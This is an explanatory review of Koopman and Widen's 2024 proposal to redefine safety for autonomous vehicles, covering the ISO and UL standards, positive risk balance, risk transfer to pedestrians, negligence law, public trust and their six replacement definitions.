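# Philip Koopman and William Widen's "Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles"

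## What did "safe" mean for a self-driving car before this paper?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that a computer can drive with no human responsible for the driving. By 2024, two definitions of "safe" were in common use for AVs. Car-industry standards equate safety with the absence of unreasonable risk (AUR). Companies addressing the public tended instead to describe an AV as safe if it caused no more harm overall than human drivers do in comparable conditions, a requirement engineers call positive risk balance (PRB).

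In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the standards still assume that a human supervises the vehicle. They also argue that causing less total harm than human drivers does not make up for the human's absence. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, helped to write UL 4600, one of the three standards that the paper criticises. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, has written about liability for crashes that computers cause and about the testing of AVs in low-income areas. The paper is the second of a pair. In the first, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (February 2024), they argued against judging an AV by total harm alone, on grounds ranging from statistics to negligence law. In the second, published that September in the proceedings of the computer-safety conference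 SafeComp, they use that argument to propose replacement wording for the standards.

### The chain of definitions in ISO 26262

Most of the industry takes its idea of AUR from ISO 26262, an international standard on functional safety, meaning roughly protection against failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The 2018 edition builds the idea from linked definitions:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
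- A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable, in its context, by "valid societal moral concepts".
- Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
- Harm is physical injury to people.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour.
- Behaviour is malfunctioning if something fails, or if the vehicle does what its designers did not intend.

A robotaxi meets a street scene it cannot interpret and stops in its lane, as designed. A fire engine comes up behind and cannot get past. The September paper's opening example is incidents of this kind in San Francisco. The standard's chain of definitions does not cover them, because the stop was intended, so there was no malfunction, and without a malfunction there is no hazard in the standard's sense. As Koopman and Widen put it, the standard implicitly assumes that a system that perfectly carries out its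 design intent will be safe.

The definition of harm is also narrow, covering only injury to people. If the delay lets a house burn down, the loss of the house does not count. Risk is defined for particular hazards. In practice, engineers list the hazards, rate each one and reduce each until none is unreasonable on its own, and then they call the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to consider how unrelated hazards interact, or to work out the risk of the vehicle as a whole.

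The rating step has another weakness for AVs. Engineers estimate how severe the harm from each hazard would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how controllable the situation is. These three estimates determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how much protection it needs. In an ordinary car, controllability depends heavily on a driver who can brake or steer to avoid harm. It is unclear what controllability should mean in a car without a driver.

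The chain of definitions depends on the word "unreasonable", but the standard gives no number for it and names nobody to judge it. The standard could hardly supply a number for every hazard in every country, but without one, each manufacturer has to set its own. Waymo (2025), the largest American robotaxi operator, published twelve criteria for deciding whether its own risk is unreasonable, and acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy.

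A standard about failing electronics could reasonably leave these things out of its definition of a safe car, because a human driver made way for fire engines, obeyed police officers in the road and stayed home in blizzards.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 added

A car in perfect working order can still be dangerous. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this problem, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". It keeps the ISO 26262 definitions of safety and risk but adds two kinds of insufficiency as sources of hazard. The specification may be incomplete because the developers never thought of some situation. Or the technology may be too limited. For example, a radar pulse does not always come back, and a parked van hides the child behind it. These weaknesses lead to dangerous behaviour only under particular circumstances, called "triggering conditions".

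In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain how such a weakness can lead to an injury. Any vehicle in traffic could in principle hit a pedestrian. This possibility becomes a hazardous event only when the vehicle behaves wrongly near a pedestrian, for example by failing to slow down, and a loss only if nobody averts the collision. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the weakness causes wrong behavior, how much time the vehicle spends near pedestrians, and how often someone can avert the collision. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both use this calculation but differ on what can start the sequence of events.

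Under ISO 21448, developers keep searching for unidentified hazardous scenarios until the risk from those still undiscovered is no longer unreasonable. The standard allows for later discoveries and corrections, but it is based on the assumption that developers can reach absence of unreasonable risk (AUR) before release. Koopman and Widen doubt this for a vehicle that will meet a very large number of different hazards, each of them rare.

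ISO 21448 also brings in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is designed to work. Limiting a safety claim to stated conditions is old engineering practice. The UK defence standard from which UL 4600 borrowed its definition of a safety case refers to "a given application in a given environment", and a pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of weather it cannot handle. An AV has no pilot to do this. If the forecast was sunny and a cloudburst arrives mid-journey, the vehicle is outside its ODD through no decision of its own, and a safety claim limited to the ODD no longer applies when the passenger most needs it. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that the definition of safety has to cover how the vehicle recognises its limits and what it does once beyond them.

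UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, goes further than either ISO standard. Its definition of loss includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals, so the burnt house would count as a loss. It covers whether risk is acceptable for the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding the separate risks together. The judgment of safety depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. After deployment, the manufacturer has to keep checking this argument against measurements from the road.

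UL 4600's definition of safety is circular. A vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, and risk is "acceptable" if it meets the level the safety case sets. The standard includes long lists of topics to encourage broad thinking, but the people who write the safety case, who usually work for the manufacturer, still choose what "safe" means. A less careful company could therefore leave the blocked fire engine out of its safety case and still argue that it had met the definition.

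### How positive risk balance became the headline

Positive risk balance (PRB) came from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister appointed in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, the president of the German automobile club, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission produced twenty rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). Under rule 2, the authorities should not license automated systems unless the systems promise at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, if that balance is positive, risks that technology cannot remove do not rule out introducing automated driving.

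The words "not unless" in rule 2 set a condition that an AV must meet, without implying that meeting it is enough. The same rule places the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations", and other rules add requirements that a total of harms can't reflect. Rule 5 calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, meaning people outside cars or otherwise easily harmed. Rule 9 forbids choosing victims by age, sex or physical condition, and offsetting one victim against another. It also forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in creating them.

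Much of this was lost in summary. A list of key findings reproduced by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, opens with PRB and calls automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. This turns a minimum condition for a licence into a reason to deploy quickly. Under the commission's own, more guarded rule 6, introducing such systems "may be" ethically mandated if they can limit damage.

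The industry then adopted the comparison with human drivers. According to the February paper by Koopman and Widen, positive risk balance (PRB) became the "guiding star" of German carmakers in particular. A 2019 industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, uses two ideas of safety without clearly connecting them. Its glossary defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk (AUR), while its stated objective appears to be PRB, described as fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. In the United States, Waymo and its then rival Cruise made the comparison with human drivers central to their public safety messages.

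*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which Koopman wrote with the engineer Michael Wagner, observed that companies usually stated PRB as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. This probably explains much of PRB's success, because a death rate is a single number that the public understands, and governments already publish the rate for human-driven cars. Rule 9 has no measure as convenient. The 2020 paper took some reasonable version of PRB as its working goal, but warned that a national average makes a poor benchmark and that a fair one should reflect the AV's own ODD and who bears the risk. Four years later, Koopman and Widen still considered PRB necessary, but no longer sufficient.

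### Why a vehicle can pass one test and fail the other

A car can satisfy either AUR or PRB without satisfying the other, because industry and American regulators assess AUR one hazard at a time, while PRB depends on the total risk.

Suppose an AV has *n* separate hazards, and the risk of each, $R_i$, is its probability multiplied by its severity. Hazard-by-hazard AUR requires $R_i \le t_i$ for every hazard, where $t_i$ is the most risk a reasonable judge would tolerate from that hazard. PRB requires $R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n \le H$, where $H$ is the harm that human drivers cause in the same conditions. An AV that meets the first requirement is guaranteed to meet the second only if the tolerances add up to no more than $H$, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this.

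Invented figures can illustrate both failures. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a given distance. One AV injures 60 over the same distance, but ten of those injuries come from a single fault that makes it ignore lowered railway barriers. This AV easily passes PRB despite a defect that any regulator would want fixed. A second AV has 200 unrelated weaknesses. Each injures an average of 0.6 people over that distance, too few for any individual risk to look unreasonable, but together they injure 120, more than the drivers the AV replaces.

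American regulators would probably catch the first vehicle and miss the second. Manufacturers certify their own new models against the federal motor vehicle standards, which consist largely of tests for conventional equipment, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act afterwards if a vehicle breaks those standards or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Its main tool is the recall, which commonly follows a run of complaints about one feature. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled cars whose driver-assistance software rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Such a recall can be based on the feature's behaviour alone, whatever the cars' overall crash rate. Koopman and Widen write in their February paper that banning a whole vehicle because its total crash rate was too high would take "a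 dramatic expansion" of NHTSA's historical approach.

This division of labour comes from how companies and regulators have used the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" (AUR), not from the phrase itself. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety cases, argues for AUR on two levels at once, with "global" criteria for the statistical performance of the whole system and "scenario-based" criteria for particular situations.

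### How UN and European rules combine the two

Regulators outside the United States had already moved the definitions closer together. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in limited motorway conditions but may ask a human to take over. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", as quoted by Nolte and colleagues. This definition uses AUR's term but sets the limit by comparison with human driving, as PRB does.

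The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also compares fully automated vehicles with human driving, but it uses a different benchmark. Nolte and colleagues attribute the UN wording to both regulations, but the EU text, as adopted in August 2022, mentions neither competence nor care. It compares the AV with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD, which makes it more exact than the UN wording about conditions. The difference in benchmark could decide a real case, because drunk and distracted drivers cause a good part of the human crash toll. An AV might therefore be safer than the average manually driven vehicle and still be less safe than a carefully driven one.

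The merger is only partial. The EU regulation keeps the ISO standards' distinction between hazards from malfunctions and hazards from insufficiencies, and requires the absence of unreasonable risk for both, but it measures "unreasonable" by the overall level of risk. UN Regulation 157 also makes its careful driver testable. For three types of motorway event, it provides two models that separate the collisions an automated system should prevent from those it could not, as the European Commission's research centre explains in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The benchmark is a simulated driver in a single situation and needs no national crash statistics.

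National laws also differ. The British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for AVs to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In Germany, where PRB began, Nolte and colleagues found two thresholds in one regulation. One clause accepts the level of danger typical of local traffic, while another requires evidence that the AV is safer than human-driven vehicles.

Both ideas have since entered global rules. A UN draft of January 2026 required automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving (2026), a European information service. The same service's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the final rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June and built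 them around a safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes both requirements in the final rules: manufacturers must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and it must drive at least as well as a competent human.

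## Why do Koopman and Widen say that being safer than a human driver is not enough?

Koopman and Widen keep positive risk balance (PRB), which means being safer than a human driver, as a necessary condition, but they object to making it the only one. PRB is harder to establish than companies suggest in their publicity, and an autonomous vehicle could achieve it while shifting danger onto pedestrians or running red lights.

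### Which human driver?

Whether an AV seems safer than a human driver can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Koopman and Widen imagine a company comparing a new AV, full of safety equipment and driving in fair weather on empty city streets, with the average American driver, whose car is twelve years old and who sometimes drives on dangerous secondary roads, in snow, or drunk. The AV would look good in this comparison even if its computer drove no better than a person.

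How safe human drivers are depends heavily on the road, the state and the driver's age. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the state's Turnpike. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a set of lecture slides, Koopman adds that deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between US states, and that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old. An AV that kept to the safest roads could therefore have a death rate several times lower than average without driving any better than people do on those roads. Statisticians can correct for much of this if they have detailed data on human crashes, and Koopman acknowledges in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the industry has made some progress. But statistics can't settle whether the baseline should include drunk drivers, which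 is a policy question.

Better equipment can also make a company's cars safer than average even if the computer drives worse than a human would. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary cars kill 100 people over some distance. Automatic emergency braking alone would cut this to 80, but switching on the computer driver raises it to 90. The company can truthfully report 10% fewer deaths, although a human driving the same car would have done better. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the better brakes hide the worse driving. They cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. Even with it on, their cars were reportedly still much safer than the national fleet. That feature needed constant human supervision, so Goodall's result does not show that robotaxis have the same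 weakness.

### How many miles are enough?

Fatal crashes are rare, so death rates take a long time to measure. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles. If an AV had exactly this rate, its chance of driving *m* million miles without a death would be $e^{-m/74}$, assuming that crashes are independent and the software never changes. This chance falls to 5% when *m* reaches 74 × ln 20, or about 222. A fleet therefore needs about 222 million miles without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A single death raises the requirement to about 350 million miles. In Britain, where Koopman and Widen put the rate at one death per 192 million miles, a fleet would need about 575 million miles without a death. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each.

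Proving a modest improvement takes far longer. If an AV's true death rate were 10% below the human rate, it would take roughly 20 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 270 deaths and the AV about 243.

Neither assumption behind these figures is reliable. Companies update their software repeatedly, and a fleet's old miles may be poor evidence about a new version that contains a serious fault. Restarting the count at every update would be too strict, since most of the software usually carries over, but adding all the miles together treats several versions as one driver. Crashes are not independent either. Every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so a faulty update or a power cut can affect hundreds of cars at once. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests to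 remote staff faster than the staff could respond, and some cars stopped at dark intersections, though nobody was hurt.

Less serious crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. Koopman and Widen accept this but question how accurately anyone can predict deaths from them. Slotkin (2026) reports in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by July 2026. Crashes involving them had killed two people, though Slotkin reports that the Waymo was not at fault in either case. The mileage is close to the 222-million-mile threshold, but Waymo's record does not meet the threshold's conditions.

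### When the danger moves to someone else

More miles would not answer their next objection, which concerns who gets hurt. In the September paper, Koopman and Widen imagine AVs that halve all road deaths while doubling the deaths of pedestrians. Koopman gives the real magnitudes: about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and 7,522 pedestrians died in 2022. In round numbers, the hypothetical looks like this:

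| Deaths per year | With human drivers | With AVs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrians | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Everyone else | 32,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The AVs pass PRB easily. However, 7,500 more pedestrians die each year, and their share of deaths rises from under a fifth to three-quarters, while deaths among everyone else fall by 85%. This is risk transfer, a rise in risk for one group of road users even if total risk falls. Koopman and Widen want to avoid it above all for vulnerable road users, such as children and road workers. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission likewise recommended that no category of road user face a greater risk of harm because of AVs, even if the total falls.

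Such a transfer can happen unintentionally. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a discussion among Koopman, Widen and two computer scientists, Koopman described testing a common computer-vision system that often failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. A car with this weakness would be especially dangerous to road workers, but they make up so small a share of road users that the car's overall crash rate might barely change.

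Risk transfer is also harder to measure than PRB. Pedestrians make up about 19% of American road deaths, so a fleet would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles without killing one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous to them than human drivers. The distance would be much greater for road workers or wheelchair users. Companies could therefore rarely use deaths alone to show that they provide the protection Koopman and Widen ask for.

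### Why a good record does not excuse a red light

In American law, negligence means failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. A court usually has to decide what that care would have been. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, the court can skip this step if someone broke a safety law, such as a traffic rule, without an excuse, because breaking the law is itself a breach of the duty of care.

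Koopman and Widen give the example of a man asleep in a car whose manufacturer has invited him to take a nap. The computer driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and the police arrest the sleeping man. If he had been driving, a court would probably find him negligent, but the law is unsettled when a computer is driving. Koopman and Widen would hold the computer driver to the same standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for it.

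A low crash rate would be no defence under that standard, because courts judge the particular act rather than the driver's overall record. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives does not earn "a coupon for one free homicide". A driver who runs a red light while drunk is still guilty after forty spotless years, though a judge may consider that record when choosing the penalty.

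This is sound law, but it doesn't fully support their claim about safety. Courts often find human drivers negligent, and we don't conclude that people should stop driving. Likewise, a manufacturer's liability for one death doesn't show that its whole fleet is unacceptably dangerous. The argument is stronger when the car breaks the law by design. In the September paper, Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that AVs cause fewer rear-end collisions if they roll through stop signs. They would still object, because the company would have automated a traffic violation in every car it runs. They think a company that considers a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

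An AV can also make the roads more dangerous without being legally at fault. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that get hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind is legally at fault every time, but the cause may be "phantom braking", in which the AV stops suddenly for no reason that drivers behind can see. Leaving these crashes out of the safety record would hide the problem. Koopman and Widen therefore want AVs to do better than human drivers both on crashes where the AV is at fault and on crashes overall.

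Counting every crash also gives credit for defensive driving. In an example based on a real collision in 2022, a robotaxi turns left in front of another car because it predicts that the other driver will turn off, as the lane markings require. The other driver goes straight, and the robotaxi stops in his path. Although he was speeding, the robotaxi could have waited. Some crashes will be unavoidable, like one Slotkin describes in which a driver going about 98 miles per hour started a chain collision that reached an empty Waymo. Counting them is fair as long as the human baseline includes unavoidable crashes too.

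### Does the public judge crash by crash?

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that people will respond to each shocking crash by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves, and most people think they drive better than average. He expects them to give the AV no credit for crashes it prevented elsewhere.

His test case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman finds five failures:

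1. Before the first collision, the robotaxi accelerated towards the woman while she was in a crosswalk, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.
2. Its sensors registered the collision in the next lane, but it did not respond until she was in its own lane.
3. It had time to stop before hitting her, though only by reacting faster than an alert human could.
4. As far as Koopman could tell, neither the robotaxi nor its support team called the emergency services. A passer-by did.
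5. It lost track of her after the impact and drove on with her underneath.

Koopman thinks a human driver might have done much the same until the car started moving again. But no reasonable driver would have forgotten running someone over seconds earlier. Koopman guesses that readers will find this failure the hardest to forgive, whatever Cruise's crash rate.

The case cannot show that the driving alone destroyed trust in Cruise, because the company also misled the authorities. Its report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits, and Cruise later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Its chief executive resigned and General Motors wound the company down. Koopman assumes away the lack of candour, which makes his question clearer but leaves him without evidence of how people would have reacted to an honest company. The crash also did not end robotaxis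 in San Francisco, where Slotkin was riding in a Waymo in January 2026.

Surveys do show widespread distrust. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis had fallen over those years and that people worried most about malfunctions. In YouGov's May poll, *Driverless Cars* (2026), 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 31% supported it.

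In the YouGov poll, 72% thought their own driving was safer than a driverless car. But 65% thought an average person's driving was safer too, so vanity about their own driving seems to explain little of the distrust. Only 21% expected widespread driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries, while 34% expected an increase. Most of these people are not rejecting AVs that they believe are safer overall, so the polls leave Koopman's prediction largely untested.

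### The lives lost by waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the best-known case against delaying AVs in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). As Koopman and Widen summarise it, AVs should be deployed once they are even 10% safer than human drivers, because people die during the wait for something better. If all American driving became 10% safer, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year. Those people are as real as the victims of a robotaxi, although nobody can identify them and the news doesn't report on them.

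Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, adds that the public holds machines to a stricter standard than people. Human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, and most of those deaths attract little attention, while the Waymos that stalled in the blackout made the local news. People also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Slotkin cites Waymo's reported rate of serious crashes, which is far below that of human drivers, and argues that this double standard causes deaths by slowing adoption.

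Koopman and Widen argue both that outcomes such as doubled pedestrian deaths would be wrong and that the public would reject them. The February paper often combines these claims in phrases like "societally unacceptable", but they need separate evidence. People have long tolerated 40,000 deaths a year from human driving, which does not make those deaths acceptable, and a frightened public might reject AVs even if their use wronged nobody.

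There is a good moral reason to object to transferring risk from passengers to pedestrians, even if total deaths fall from 40,000 to 20,000, as in the table above. A child who walks to school, or someone who cannot afford robotaxis, faces the extra danger and gets little of the protection. A defender of net risk can reply that people would presumably choose the 20,000 deaths if they did not know whether they would be a pedestrian or a passenger, but real people do know something about which they will be. This objection would hold even if all press coverage of AVs were favorable.

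This argument does not settle how long everyone else should wait. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough"*, Koopman concedes that meeting the other requirements may at first mean saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives". Neither he nor Widen estimates how many. In the pedestrian example, each year of delay means a net 20,000 more deaths. If engineers could fix the danger to pedestrians in a few months, waiting would be easy to defend, but a ten-year wait would mean 200,000 more deaths. A middle course may be possible, as it was with airbags, one of Slotkin's examples. Early designs inflated so hard that they killed some people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags in cars and let manufacturers reduce the force.

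The measurement problem also weakens Kalra and Groves's argument. A company can't use deaths to show that its AV is 10% safer than human drivers until the AV has driven billions of miles, so an early launch at that threshold would depend on a forecast. In the 2021 discussion, Widen warned against deploying AVs that are less safe than human drivers in the hope of later gains, a policy he called "losses now, gains later". Kalra and Groves's threshold does not permit this, but early in a deployment nobody may be able to tell whether an AV meets the threshold or is less safe than a human driver.

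Slotkin also accuses the public of demanding perfection. Koopman says he does not demand it, and that once an AV meets every requirement, there is no reason to hold it back for further improvement. But in 2021 he said AVs needed to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers, and a company could fairly call the top of that range close to perfection. He chose that level partly as a margin for error and partly because the public would see each victim but none of the people saved.

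Slotkin and Koopman agree more than their titles suggest about the prediction that the public will reject AVs. Slotkin writes that "data doesn't cure fear" and, like Koopman, wants companies to be open about their mistakes. But Slotkin expects fear to fade as people use the cars. In the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. People who were already comfortable were probably more likely to try one, so the gap does not show that riding changed their minds. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them considered using it, which is harder to reconcile with simple rejection.

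## What definitions do they propose, and do they work?

In February 2024 Koopman and Widen argued that "safer than a human driver" is not a sufficient test. In their September paper they turn to the wording of the standards. They start with incidents on American roads, identify which part of a human driver's job was left undone in each, and redefine six terms to cover those parts.

### Four jobs the human driver used to do

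In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of a bus it was following. The bus had a pivot in the middle, and the robotaxi's software tracked the front half and disregarded the back half. Few engineers would have listed this hazard before launch. Koopman and Widen expect many more such surprises, because public roads may present a "heavy tail" of hazards, each very rare but numerous enough to matter together. Suppose 10,000 different hazards each turn up once in 100 million miles. Together they would produce one every 10,000 miles, and fixing a hundred of them would lower that rate by only 1%. Koopman and Widen would make finding and fixing hazards missed before release part of the definition of safety engineering for as long as the vehicle is in use, whereas car makers have traditionally treated a defect found after release as a failure of development.

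A human driver also knows when to stop driving. Robotaxis have entered streets that emergency crews had closed, dragging downed power lines and yellow barrier tape, and one got stuck in wet concrete at a construction site. A person understands that the tape means to keep out, but a computer driver may classify it as a flimsy strip of plastic that poses no collision threat. Machine learning has particular trouble here because the system must recognize that something is important when its training never marked it as such. Koopman and Widen respond by removing the limit to "a given environment" from UL 4600's definition of a safety case. A manufacturer would then have to show what its vehicle does outside its operational design domain (ODD), though the safety case could make human operators responsible for enforcing the ODD's limits.

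San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the figure at 74. Nobody could definitively show that any of these had injured a person. Often the robotaxi left other people to deal with a problem it had caused without crashing. Koopman and Widen doubt that a design team could analyse every hazard in a city's traffic, so they suggest rules of behaviour. An AV might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, even if its software estimates a low risk of collision. It might have to avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck. To allow for such rules, their definitions of risk and safety constraint refer to stakeholders, who include people far outside the design team.

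Finally, a definition of safety has to cover obeying the law and ordinary ethics. Tesla's cars made rolling stops because engineers had programmed them to, not because of a malfunction. The concern about where companies test isn't about malfunctions either. Of the fire department's 74 reports, 11 came from in or around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. A robotaxi would meet more fire engines there than elsewhere, so the count is weak evidence of unfairness. But the ethical objection is that residents of an already troubled district bear the risk of somebody else's experiment, and this does not depend on the count. Koopman and Widen therefore extend the definition of risk to include patterns of losses, and let ethics and equity limit what engineers may optimise.

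### The six definitions

In paraphrase, the proposed terms are:

- A **loss** is any adverse outcome, including death or injury to people or animals and damage to property, the environment or the vehicle itself. It also includes "negative societal externalities", such as obstructing other road users. Blame has no bearing on whether a loss occurred.
- **Risk** combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders.
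- A **safety constraint** is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system.
- A system is **acceptable** if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. Koopman and Widen want engineers to avoid the bare word "safe".
- A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints.
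- **Safety engineering** is the methodical work of ensuring this throughout the system's life. Driving a large number of test miles is not enough. The work has to include hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation and feedback from the road.

Koopman and Widen's new definition of risk replaces severity with importance to stakeholders. In the usual calculation, ten identical minor injuries count ten times as much as one. Under the new definition, they can count for more if all ten happen to wheelchair users, or if the company saw the trend and did nothing. A consequence can also be grave enough to override everything else, however improbable it is.

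The larger change is from reducing one quantity to meeting every constraint. As before, $R_i$ is the risk from one hazard, $t_i$ the limit on it and $H$ the harm that human drivers cause. Let $G_j$ be the harm that AVs cause to one group of road users, such as pedestrians, and $H_j$ the harm that human drivers cause to that group. A set of constraints might then look like this:

- Positive risk balance (PRB): $R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n \le H$
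- Absence of unreasonable risk (AUR): $R_i \le t_i$ for every hazard
- No risk transfer: $G_j \le H_j$ for every group
- A rule of behaviour: the vehicle comes to a full stop at every stop sign

AVs that halved all road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths would meet the PRB constraint but fail the risk-transfer constraint. If a single score gave pedestrian deaths more weight, a large enough gain for passengers could still outweigh the harm to pedestrians. Separate constraints prevent this because a gain on one can't make up for a failure on another.

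### The fire engine under both schemes

The robotaxi in the earlier example stops in its lane, as designed, and hits nobody. But it could delay a fire engine behind it by four minutes, and a flat could burn out.

| | ISO 26262 | Proposed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction? | No, so there is no hazard | Not required |
| Harm or loss? | None, because nobody was hurt | The delay and the burnt flat |
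| Whose view counts? | "Societal moral concepts", with no named judge | Stakeholders, including firefighters and residents |
| Result | No risk to reduce | Unacceptable if a constraint forbids blocking emergency vehicles |

ISO 26262 excludes this case at the first row, and would even if someone had died in the fire, so counting property damage as harm would not fix the problem. ISO 21448 does better, because engineers could treat the missing rule about fire engines as a gap in the specification if the delay could injure someone. UL 4600 would also count the damage to the flat, if the people who write the safety case thought of it. The proposal improves much less on UL 4600 than on ISO 26262.

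Engineers call such a stop a "minimal risk condition". ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a November 2024 draft of the automated driving specification ISO/TS 5083, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of an incident, and adds that it "integrates the meaning of avoidance of unreasonable risk". On that reading, a robotaxi parked in front of a fire engine would nearly count as a success. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) disagree, arguing that the stop is only the least risky option at that moment and may not be safe. They found that European, German, Swiss and American rules and the ISO standards describe how to reach the stop but give no detailed procedure for getting the car moving again.

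The proposed definitions classify the stop correctly, but applying them wouldn't get the robotaxi out of the lane. It stopped because it could not tell where it was safe to go, and a rule to pull over for fire engines would require it to move. A remote operator might help. Kröger and Brettin, who studied private cars, say the operator would have to understand the scene inside and outside the car, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, and plan a way back into traffic, perhaps while watching several other vehicles. They consider errors rather likely, at least until operators gain experience.

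German regulation already contains something like the missing constraint, requiring the immediate removal of an AV whose minimal-risk stop endangers traffic or its flow. Nolte and colleagues call this contradictory because even the least risky stop leaves some risk, so the rule taken literally could apply to every stop. A usable constraint would need numerical limits, such as how many minutes a robotaxi may block an emergency vehicle and how often. The definitions allow for such limits but don't set any.

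### Good enough on every count

In 2026 Koopman called the approach "satisficing", a term Herbert Simon had proposed almost eighty years earlier. Someone who satisfices sets a threshold for each requirement and accepts the first option that meets them all, without searching for the best. Koopman compares the requirements to air and water. A person shut in a room for several days needs enough of both, and extra air does not make up for a lack of water.

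He offers eight example constraints, most of them set by comparison with people:

1. PRB: no more statistical harm than comparable human-driven vehicles cause.
2. Defensive driving: as good at avoiding crashes as a competent commercial driver.
3. No risk transfer: no substantive increase in risk for an identifiable group of road users.
4. AUR: no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
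5. Road rules: obedience, except where a reasonable human driver would have good cause to deviate.
6. Non-negligence: nothing that could cost a human driver a licence.
7. Standards: conformance to the industry's own safety and security standards.
8. The transport system: no rise in harm per head of population, whether from extra driving or from passengers leaving public transport.

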